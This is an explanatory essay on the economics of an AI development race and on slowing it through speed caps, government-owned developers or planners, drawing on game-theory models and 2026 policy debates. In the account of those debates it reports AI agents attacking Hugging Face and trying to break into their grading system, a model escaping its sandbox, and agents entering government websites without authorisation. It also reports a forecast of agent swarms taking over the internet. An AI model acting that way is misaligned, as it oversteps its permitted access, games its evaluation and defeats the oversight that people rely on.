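# Speed caps, government-owned developers and national or global planners as ways to slow an AI race

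## The race, the three interventions and where the debate stands

In an AI race, the first developer to reach transformative AI gets a large extra reward, so each developer gains by moving faster than its rivals. Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A developer in a hurry spends less time on testing and safeguards, and the resulting accidents could hurt many people who have no stake in who wins. The three broad ways to slow the race are a binding cap on how fast anyone may advance, a state-owned developer, and a planner who sets the pace for a whole country or the world.

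### A race between two developers

Suppose that two companies, A and B, each choose between a careful pace and a fast one. Whichever arrives first collects a prize worth 100, and if a catastrophe happens on the way neither collects anything. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both are careful, 25 percent if one of them is fast and 40 percent if both are. At equal speeds each company has an even chance of arriving first, while a fast company beats a careful one four times in five. These figures are invented, and only their pattern matters. Multiplying the prize by the chance of winning it and by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives what each company can expect:

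| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | A 45, B 45 | A 15, B 60 |
| **A fast** | A 60, B 15 | A 30, B 30 |

A does better by going fast whether B is careful (60 against 45) or fast (30 against 15). The same is true for B, so both go fast and each expects 30, although each could have had 45 if both had been careful. Economists call this outcome an equilibrium because neither company can gain by changing its own choice alone. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma because each company's best choice leaves both worse off. Both would go fast even if they knew the catastrophe figures exactly, so better information about risk does not by itself end a race.

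The trap depends on how much speed helps. If a fast company beat a careful one less than 60% of the time, each company would do better to be careful, whatever its rival did, and no intervention would be needed.

### What each intervention changes

A speed cap is a binding limit on how fast AI capability may advance. A regulator can limit capability directly or limit something that drives it, such as the share of computing power a developer spends on improving its models. In the example, a cap removes the fast option. If it binds both companies, each expects 45 and the chance of catastrophe falls from 40 percent to 10 percent. If it binds only A, then B goes fast and A is left with 15. A cap therefore has to bind every developer in the race at once. This is also why a company can sincerely want a common cap yet refuse to slow down alone.

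A government-owned developer is one that the state owns or controls, whether the state founded it or took it over. Ownership changes what one developer wants but leaves the available options the same. Suppose the state owns A, and a catastrophe would cause the public a loss of L that a private company ignores. Whatever B does, going fast adds 15 to A's expected prize and 15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so A chooses the careful pace if L is above 100. B, still private, keeps going fast, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 25 percent. A government may also want the prize more than shareholders do. If it values winning at 300, perhaps for military reasons, A slows down only if L is above 300.

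A planner is an imagined decision-maker who sets the pace for everyone in its charge to maximise their total welfare. This intervention changes who decides. Each company could pick only its own row or column of the table, but a planner in charge of both can pick any cell. It picks the one where both companies are careful, because the two payoffs there add up to 90, against 75 or 60 elsewhere, even before the public's losses are counted. A global planner counts everyone's welfare, while a national planner counts only its own country's. If B is abroad, the planner in A's country controls only A's row and is in much the same position as A was. Economists use the planner mainly as a yardstick, comparing what it would choose with what the race produces. That choice can then be used to set the level of a cap, so the two proposals are not always rivals.

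### Hazard

The example gave each pace a single chance of catastrophe. Proposals to slow down involve delays measured in months, so assessing them requires a monthly rate. This rate, called the hazard, is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month, given that none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards over a period.

The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 - e^(-H). The chance of avoiding catastrophe in a very short interval is one minus the hazard in that interval, and multiplying these chances across the period gives e^(-H). A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11.3 percent. Adding the monthly hazards gives nearly the same answer when they are low, but it overstates the risk because a later month matters only if the world has survived the earlier ones. At 10 percent a month,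 the sum for the year is 1.2, which is too large to be a probability.

Whether a delay lowers H depends on where the hazard comes from. State hazard builds with time spent at one level, while step hazard comes with each advance. Someone crossing a wide road with no traffic lights and a narrow island in the middle faces state hazard while standing on the island and step hazard when stepping into the next lane. Waiting on the island adds to the state hazard, and it reduces the step hazard only if the walker uses the time to look at the traffic.

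With AI, state hazard includes the ongoing misuse of existing models. Step hazard includes the chance that a newly trained, more capable model behaves in ways its developer did not foresee and cannot stop. A slower pace means more months at each level of capability, which adds state hazard but makes the steps safer if developers use the time well. An extra month of delay can raise total danger if it adds more state hazard than it removes step hazard.

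### How slowing down became a live question in 2026

Campaigners had called for a pause in AI development as early as 2023. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short open letter named for the frontier, the most capable models at a given time. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do much of the work of building their successors, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, the same problem shown in the two-company table. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" this automated development.

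The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Published signature counts differ because people kept signing. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) gave the count on the day of publication. The letter's page showed 1,171 a day later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the number above 1,200 on 30 July, and the software writer Simon Willison quoted 1,324 at the start of August. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. As Stan pointed out, the signatories wanted the option to slow down in case they came to need it, but were not calling for an immediate slowdown.

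That left open what the option would consist of. In *Should we pace AI self improvement*, Fist and Khan treated "What does 'pacing' actually mean?" as the first question to settle before judging the letter as policy. Amodei (2026) gave one answer on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing, he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He does not mean halting training or technical progress.

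Amodei gave two reasons for wanting this now. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and he did not derive it from a model or a measured rate.

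His plan has three steps. First, companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. This is the only step a company can take alone, and Anthropic committed to it regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some such agreements raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

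Amodei also addressed the question raised by the road-crossing example of what anyone would do with the extra time. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show the failures that worried people. Researchers can now study those failures in current models, so he believes that an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, though he gave no figure. In effect, he argues that extra time now reduces step hazard more than it would have in 2023.

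Rival executives joined him within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer formerly called xAI, endorsed the idea after an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the evening. Berkowitz doubted whether the four companies meant the same thing by "slow". Their other statements, collected a few days later in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), support that doubt. Altman expected progress to stay rapid, but slower than it could be. Hassabis had proposed a standards body, probably paid for by industry, to test models for national security risks. Musk wanted competitors to examine each other's new models for a week or two.

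Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, read the episode much as the table would suggest. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, described companies unwilling to slow down without assurance that the others would not take advantage. He added a pressure that the table leaves out. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and investors do not reward delay. (Altman had just postponed OpenAI's sale, citing safety work.)

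Not every executive accepted that companies were trapped in a race. According to Huamani, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company already had an incentive to move at a safe pace because it faced "significant liability" for harm, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said market forces made new laws unnecessary. In the example, Zuckerberg's claim would mean that the law already makes a private company count L. That is plausible for ordinary accidents, where a court can make the company pay. It is much less plausible for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, because the company cannot lose more than its full value.

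The most influential objection in Washington concerned China. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that if American companies slowed down, adversaries without the same scruples would catch up. Amodei had already conceded much of this. In a passage that Berkowitz quoted, he wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as the lead of US companies over Chinese ones allows, and that if they went further, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how large the lead is and how likely China is to join an agreement. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, China publicly promoted cooperation and rejected the description of AI governance as a contest.

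Sacks also complained that the whole campaign might be a bid for regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that suit them and hinder newcomers. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Karpf (2026), writing from a quite different political position in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. This objection is compatible with wanting a slower pace, but it bears on who should be the planner.

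President Trump opposed a slowdown. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not come about (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that his administration already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). His position had softened a little by the end of the month, when the White House agreed voluntary commitments with the developers.

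OpenAI had twice stopped some of its own work. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, entered government websites without authorisation. This pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

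These pauses show that a leading developer can slow down without a common rule, at least for a week or two and after an embarrassing failure. They were not speed caps, because OpenAI chose when each began and what would end it, and no rival had to stop.

By November, Amodei had moved from a plan to an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build it first. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further, pushing to force a pause and to make the most advanced AI illegal.

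## Finding out why competing developers go too fast

In the two-company example, a company gained by going faster because it became more likely to win the prize and because its rival bore part of the extra danger. These causes call for different remedies. Weakening the link between arriving early and winning would slow companies that hurry for the prize. It would do much less to slow companies that hurry because others bear most of the danger. A regulator would have to make those companies pay for the danger or forbid it. Economists have tried to work out how much each cause contributes, but so far they have had to use models because no race to transformative AI has finished and provided data.

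*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model, which appeared as a journal article in 2016. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c - s builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 - s. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. The same cut adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain offsets the added risk at s = µ/(en), so danger rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill matters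 more. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Information about capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero if nobody knows any capability, 33 percent if each team knows its own and 42 percent if each knows both. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) classes this as a static game because each team decides only once, so it cannot show what a month of delay would be worth.

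### A takeoff in months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which months do matter. It covers a takeoff period that starts when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Capability is measured on an index that runs from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end.

A developer's main resource is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it uses. In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever anyone decides. Each developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and the fraction it spends on capability research is called its research share. At full speed, the research share is 50 percent, safety research gets 5 percent and customers get 45 percent.

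The pace of progress depends on how much compute goes into research and on how good the current models are, since the models help with the work. Gan assumed that quadrupling the compute doubles the pace, and that the same compute produces ten times as much progress at the end of takeoff as at the start. Progress therefore accelerates, and the first half of the capability index takes about 15 months of an 18-month full-speed takeoff. Halving the share of compute used for research to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff only to about 22 months, because a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each later level.

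Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later level less dangerous. The hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(-S)

where both kinds of hazard depend on the capability level. With 5 percent of compute on safety, a year adds about 1.03 to S and so multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. The formula assumes that lessons from weak models go on protecting people from strong ones. That is too generous if Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to show the failures that matter.

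Most of the headline numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. The example has three companies and an 18-month takeoff. It puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These are the group's judgments, and Gan treats them as an illustrative scenario. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Gan assumes that state hazard and step hazard each make up half of this total, and that three quarters of the total falls in the second half of the capability index. At full speed, a developer passes through most of the danger in the last three months.

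### What one more month is worth

Gan defined the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard. V combines the benefit of extra safety knowledge and the drawback of extra exposure.

The calculation raises the research share by one percentage point from its full-speed value of 50 percent. The takeoff then ends about 0.112 months sooner, and cumulative hazard rises by about 0.0093. Dividing the increase in hazard by the time saved gives 0.083 per month, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month. Conversely, an extra month lowers cumulative hazard by roughly 0.083. This reduces the probability by only about two percentage points, from 75 percent to just under 73.

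Extra knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 for the month, and extra exposure raises it by about 0.026. The net effect could easily be an increase instead. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, so V would be negative at every research share and neither a racing developer nor a regulator would have reason to slow down. In the baseline, V rises with the research share, because a developer with a lower share moves more slowly and has already removed most of the hazard that further delay could remove. Gan's comparison of racing with coordination depends on this relationship.

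### The three hurdles

A decision-maker accepts another month of delay only if V is at least as large as the loss from that month. Gan calls this minimum value of V the hurdle. Its size depends on who decides and what they stand to lose.

Suppose N developers, each with an existing business worth B, compete for a commercial prize worth W that only one of them can win. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the prize and all N businesses. Each month of delay reduces the value of money by a fraction r, the monthly discount rate. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against any given rival by e^k, where k is the contest sensitivity. At k = 0 the prize is a lottery in which arriving early does not help, and at very high k the first to arrive almost always wins. The prize's share of everything at stake is p = W/(W + NB).

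Under a common rule, all N developers must use the same research share, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. Another month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by V but brings a loss of r. It doesn't change any developer's odds of winning, because all of them are delayed equally. The rule therefore includes the extra month if V is at least r.

When each developer decides alone and the prize is a lottery, a month's delay by one developer reduces cumulative hazard by only V/N, because its research produces one Nth of the industry's hazard. The developer still bears the full loss r from arriving late, while the other N - 1 developers get the same reduction in hazard without waiting. It accepts the delay if V/N is at least r, or V is at least Nr. Gan calls the difference between this rule and the common rule the hazard externality. An externality is an effect of one party's choice that others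 bear.

Suppose speed also helps to win the prize. In a level race each developer wins with probability 1/N, and delaying by a month lowers a developer's own probability by k × (1/N) × (1 - 1/N). The further expected loss is W times that reduction. As a fraction of the developer's expected holdings, B + W/N, this loss is k(N - 1)p/N. The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + k(N - 1)p/N, which means V must be at least Nr + k(N - 1)p, the racing hurdle.

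Gan's baseline has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a contest sensitivity of 7.5 percent a month and a prize worth half of everything at stake. The racing hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month after rounding. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against one rival by 2.5, and a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time. In each case, research settles at the share where V equals the hurdle:

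| | Hurdle | Percent a month | Research share | Takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common rule** | r | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Separate developers, no contest** | Nr | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Racing developers** | Nr + k(N - 1)p | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

To accept a month's delay, a racing developer requires 33 times as much added safety as the common rule does. The table also shows why a voluntary pledge to adopt the common rule's pace would not hold. At that pace, a month's delay yields far less than the 8.3 percent a racing developer requires, so each developer would gain by speeding up again.

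The 69-month figure is less reliable than the order of the rows. A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt at first, and takeoff ends within six years only because compute keeps doubling every six months, growing almost three thousandfold. The result also depends on safety knowledge accumulating at the same rate throughout, until it cuts the hazard by more than 99.7 percent. When Gan doubled the length of a full-speed takeoff to 36 months, the common rule stretched it to 84 months and the probability of catastrophe was 4 percent. A common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months does much worse, with a 47 percent probability of catastrophe. None of these rules accounts for losses to people outside the industry.

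### How much of the haste comes from the contest

Racing developers face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. Removing only the contest lowers the probability to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap, so the prize might seem to explain almost all of it.

The contest accounts for less of the gap when the causes are removed in the opposite order. Suppose each developer has to count all the hazard from its own research but still competes for the prize. Its hurdle is then r + k(N - 1)p/N, or 2.75 percent a month. It puts 3.1 percent of its compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest as well lowers the probability from 33 to 6 percent, which closes 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

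The order matters because the causes multiply each other, so the race can't be divided neatly into a part due to each. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard needs three times as much added safety to justify giving up any given private gain, including better odds of winning. The contest therefore adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle when developers ignore two thirds of their hazard, but only 2.5 when they count all of it. In this scenario, neither cause alone would produce a research share anywhere near 50 percent.

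The contest's part also depends on how dangerous full speed is. Gan repeated the exercise with a full-speed catastrophe probability of 25 percent, again fitting the model so that racing developers choose a 50 percent research share:

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing hurdle, percent a month** | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| **Catastrophe probability under a common rule** | 5.8% | 3.8% |
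| **Share of the gap closed, contest removed before the externality** | 91% | 69% |
| **Share of the gap closed, contest removed after it** | 39% | 20% |
| **Average of the two orders** | 65% | 44% |

The fall results from how Gan fitted the contest. There are no data on how strongly a month's head start affects the chance of commercial leadership, so Gan imposed the 50 percent research share and chose the contest sensitivity that would make developers pick it. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percent a month in both columns. At the higher risk, a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent, so it takes a strong contest to explain why developers refuse it. At the lower risk, a month is worth only 1.7 percent, and the contest has to account for about 1 percent.

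The contest's estimated effect is a residual, so it includes any reason for hurrying that the fit leaves out, such as developers believing the danger is much smaller than 75 percent. The finding that the prize dominates is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that developers know the risk and agree on it.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the externality are enough in the model to push developers past a 50 percent research share, even without a contest. A probability that low is plausible. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, although those figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff and should be higher if they did. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent even at full speed should conclude from the model that the race can be explained without the prize,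 and should look first at who bears the risk.

Gan also varied the other assumptions one at a time. When the full-speed catastrophe probability was 25 percent or more, removing the contest before the externality closed between 69 and 96 percent of the gap. It closed 58 percent of the gap when the probability was 20 percent, 35 percent when it was 15 percent, and none at the limit of about 11.8 percent. When a full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no contest sensitivity makes developers settle at a 50 percent research share, because the danger is concentrated in so few months that moving through it faster considerably reduces exposure. With the contest at its baseline strength, developers in a 12-month takeoff put everything except the safety share into research.

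The reason developers go too fast also affects how much safety work can help. Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent without changing the competition between them. Racing developers responded by moving all their remaining compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to about 54 percent. The same safety share under a common rule gave 4 percent. Developers also sped up when safety research became more productive. A 25 percent improvement would have cut the risk to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but the faster pace left it at 66 percent. Safety work still helped a great deal in both cases. Developers gave up part of the gain to go faster because a safer takeoff makes each month of delay less valuable, while the prize for arriving early stays the same.

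### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's model, a policy under which every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings removes both causes without limiting research. All developers then work from the same frontier, so one that does more research advances its rivals as fast as itself. This ends the contest, because each developer wins the prize with probability 1/N whatever it does.

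Making findings public also removes the hazard externality, though the reason is less obvious. When findings are private, a developer that speeds up keeps all the benefit of its own earlier arrival and adds one Nth of the hazard. When findings are public, its extra research is only one Nth of the total that moves the shared frontier, so its effect on its own arrival date is one Nth as large. The two fractions cancel, and the developer compares V with r as the common rule would. With three developers, the average research share settles at 0.06 percent, compared with 0.33 percent if only the contest disappeared.

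For this to work, developers have to publish all their findings immediately. A developer that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the contest. Research that it never releases gives it a private reason to speed up. Publication also reaches foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, and sharing findings only among domestic developers would require a way to keep foreign ones from reading them. Real open releases have all these gaps. A developer that publishes a finished model after months of private use, and keeps its training methods secret, is still competing with the others.

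The result has another limit that matters for policy. Gan models the catastrophe as developers losing control of their AI, and leaves out people who want to do harm. Public findings may help those people too. Publishing how much compute goes to safety would be easier and less dangerous, but it does not have the same effect, because capability findings stay private and developers keep their head starts.

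### How many developers there are and what they have to spend

The racing hurdle grows with the number of developers because each one takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard and has more rivals from whom it can take the prize. In Gan's scenario, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two developers, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Research rises from 11 percent of compute to 50 and then 95 percent, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent to 75 and then 81 percent. Merging three developers into two in this scenario would therefore reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, which is still far above the 6 percent under a common rule.

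These figures are based on the assumption that an additional developer adds danger only by making everyone go faster. Gan also tried the more natural assumption that each additional frontier brings its own hazard. The contest part of the hurdle then peaks at three developers, so research shares can fall as more join. Total risk still rose with each developer added, from one to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They study the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Gan gives every developer its own compute and fixes its safety share, whereas the firms in this paper's model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI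 first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, but the firms race anyway.

An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose that AGI has a 70 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 60, whoever built it, and that a safe AGI earns its builder 100 and other firms nothing. The builder can expect 30 - 42, or -12, so a firm would rather that nobody built it. But if an equally dangerous rival is certain to go ahead, a firm that stays out can expect -42, so winning is less bad. Dziuda gave this reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public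 policy school. A catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they were in the market, she said, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

This model could also explain the executives' support for regulation in September 2026. Karpf and Sacks suspected self-interest, which is enough to produce such support in the model. A firm in a race with negative expected value gains from a rule that slows every firm, even if it doesn't care about the public or want protection from newcomers. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris much the same thing, that firms may support common constraints because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

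*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also attributes developers' haste to fear of coming second, which leads them to undervalue the option to wait. Its evidence that they sacrifice safety for speed includes the closure of safety teams at major AI laboratories. These closures are weak evidence, because a company may close a safety team for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, giving each firm more money and compute always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can do safety work alongside capability work, while past the critical number of firms, extra resources make it more dangerous. A tax or quota on compute would therefore delay AGI in either case, but in a concentrated industry it could also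 make the AGI that eventually arrives less safe.

Dziuda concluded that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The paper also considers having a cautious public developer enter the race. Before choosing between supporting firms and rationing their compute, a government would need to know whether its industry has more or fewer developers than the critical number. Counting the leading developers would not be enough, because the critical number depends on the incentives in the model and nobody has measured it for the actual industry.

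### When competition makes firms wait

Competition does not always make developers rush. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied two firms that can release an AI product now or later. The product may be unsafe, and a firm pays for only part of the harm it causes. A firm that waits can run its own imperfect tests or watch what happens to a rival that releases first. A firm that releases before its rival gets a larger market share.

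That advantage can lead both firms to release early when their combined profits would be higher if both waited. Early release becomes more likely as the early mover's advantage grows and as the two technologies become more alike. Similarity matters because taking market share from a rival is worth something only if both products turn out to be safe. When both firms build on similar methods, one product being safe makes it more likely that the other is too, so the early mover is more likely to have a real competitor to take customers from.

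Firms can also wait too long, which happens when their own tests are poor and they would learn a lot from a rival's experience. Each firm then waits for the other to try the product on the public, and fewer release early than would maximise their combined profits. For a given early-mover advantage, as the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. At still higher risk, neither firm releases early, which also maximises their combined profits.

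This model fits a product that a firm can withdraw once it proves harmful, and Choi and colleagues assume that withdrawal prevents any further harm. It fits much less well when an AI system escapes its developer's control or is dangerous before release. For a regulator, the model is mainly useful as a warning about remedies. Measures that reduce the disadvantage of arriving late would help if firms are moving too fast, but could make matters worse if they are waiting too long. Choi and colleagues suggest setting liability so that firms' joint interest matches the public's, and then reducing the early mover's advantage and the similarity between technologies. They doubt that governments have good tools for the latter, and see direct regulation of risky releases as a possible alternative.

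### Competition or coordination

In the two-company table each company did better by going fast whatever the other did. A greater danger can change that. Keep the same prize of 100 and the same odds of winning, but let the chance of catastrophe be 50 percent if one company is fast and 75 percent if both are:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | A 45, B 45 | A 10, B 40 |
| **A fast** | A 40, B 10 | A 12.5, B 12.5 |

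If B is careful, A now does better by being careful too (45 against 40). If B is fast, A still does slightly better by going fast (12.5 against 10). So there are two equilibria, one where both companies are careful and one where both go fast. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because each company would slow down if it were sure the other would too.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when a race takes this form. In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Only developing the technology is dangerous, so a firm that stops keeps its profits and adds no more risk. Each further step raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but puts all of them at risk. If another month of progress would permanently raise profits by 4 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of losing them all, the firm does better to continue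 even if its rival stops. Once the risk exceeds the gain, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival also stops.

A race can therefore begin as competition and turn into a coordination problem as the technology becomes more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh proved that if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and is sure the other is rational, neither goes past the point where the hazard overtakes the gain. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, both may race until there is a disaster.

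Public statements do not settle which kind of race the leading developers are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Their preference for a joint pause fits either table. Amodei's worry about enforcement makes most sense in a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company has a reason to speed up when it sees its rival slow down.

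## Checking whether developers would slow down without a binding rule

A government considering a speed cap should first find out whether developers would slow down without one, either because racing is bad for their own business or because they have promised one another that they will. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again. Fudenberg and Koh dropped that assumption in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms can slow down, pause and speed up again at any time. Each firm may therefore hold back because it expects its rival to respond to any increase in speed by racing.

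### When self-interest is enough

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between zero, which is a pause, and one, the fastest possible, and their capability grows at that speed. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk may grow with the distance above the threshold. All of the risk is state hazard, which lasts as long as capability is above the threshold, so a firm that pauses there stays in danger until safety catches up.

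Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. When both firms race, their profits grow at α - β. When both keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α - β), but there is no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 - g)(α - β) to growth. If the hazard is lower than that, joint pacing cannot last, because either firm could do better by racing, however its rival responded.

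If the hazard is higher, both firms would prefer to pace, but each may still race if it expects the other to. The hazard depends on whichever firm is more capable, so slowing down helps only a firm that is ahead, and only until its rival catches up. During that time the leader avoids the hazard but gives up (1 - g)α in its own profit growth. Once the hazard exceeds this amount, a leader at the threshold slows down even against a rival that never will, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

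Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 40 percent and lowers its rival's by 30 percent, that the threshold rises at half of full speed, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above it. These figures are invented. They give the following boundaries:

| Hazard | In the example | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 - g)(α - β)** | Below 5% a year | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
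| **Between the two boundaries** | 5% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| **Above (1 - g)α** | Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not constant racing |

Where the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

In the middle row, the firms may only need to coordinate. At a hazard of 10 percent a year and a discount rate of 15 percent, each firm's future is worth 10 years of current profits if both pace and 6.7 years if both race. The firms could therefore sustain an agreement to pace without outside enforcement. Each would pace as long as the other had always done so, and after any breach both would race for good. A government could help by bringing the firms together and confirming what each was doing, without imposing penalties. In the top row, the threat of a permanent race would not deter the firms, because they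 prefer racing anyway. Slowing them would take a binding rule or a change in what they stand to lose.

The boundaries are based only on the firms' profits. A hazard of 4 percent a year falls in the top row of the example, yet over ten years it means a one-in-three chance of disaster. If the disaster also harmed the public, the firms would race despite a danger that almost anyone else would want to avoid. "Low-risk" in this model therefore means low relative to the firms' gains, and a low-risk race may be where the case for a binding rule is strongest. Firms that had to bear part of the public's losses would slow down at lower hazards.

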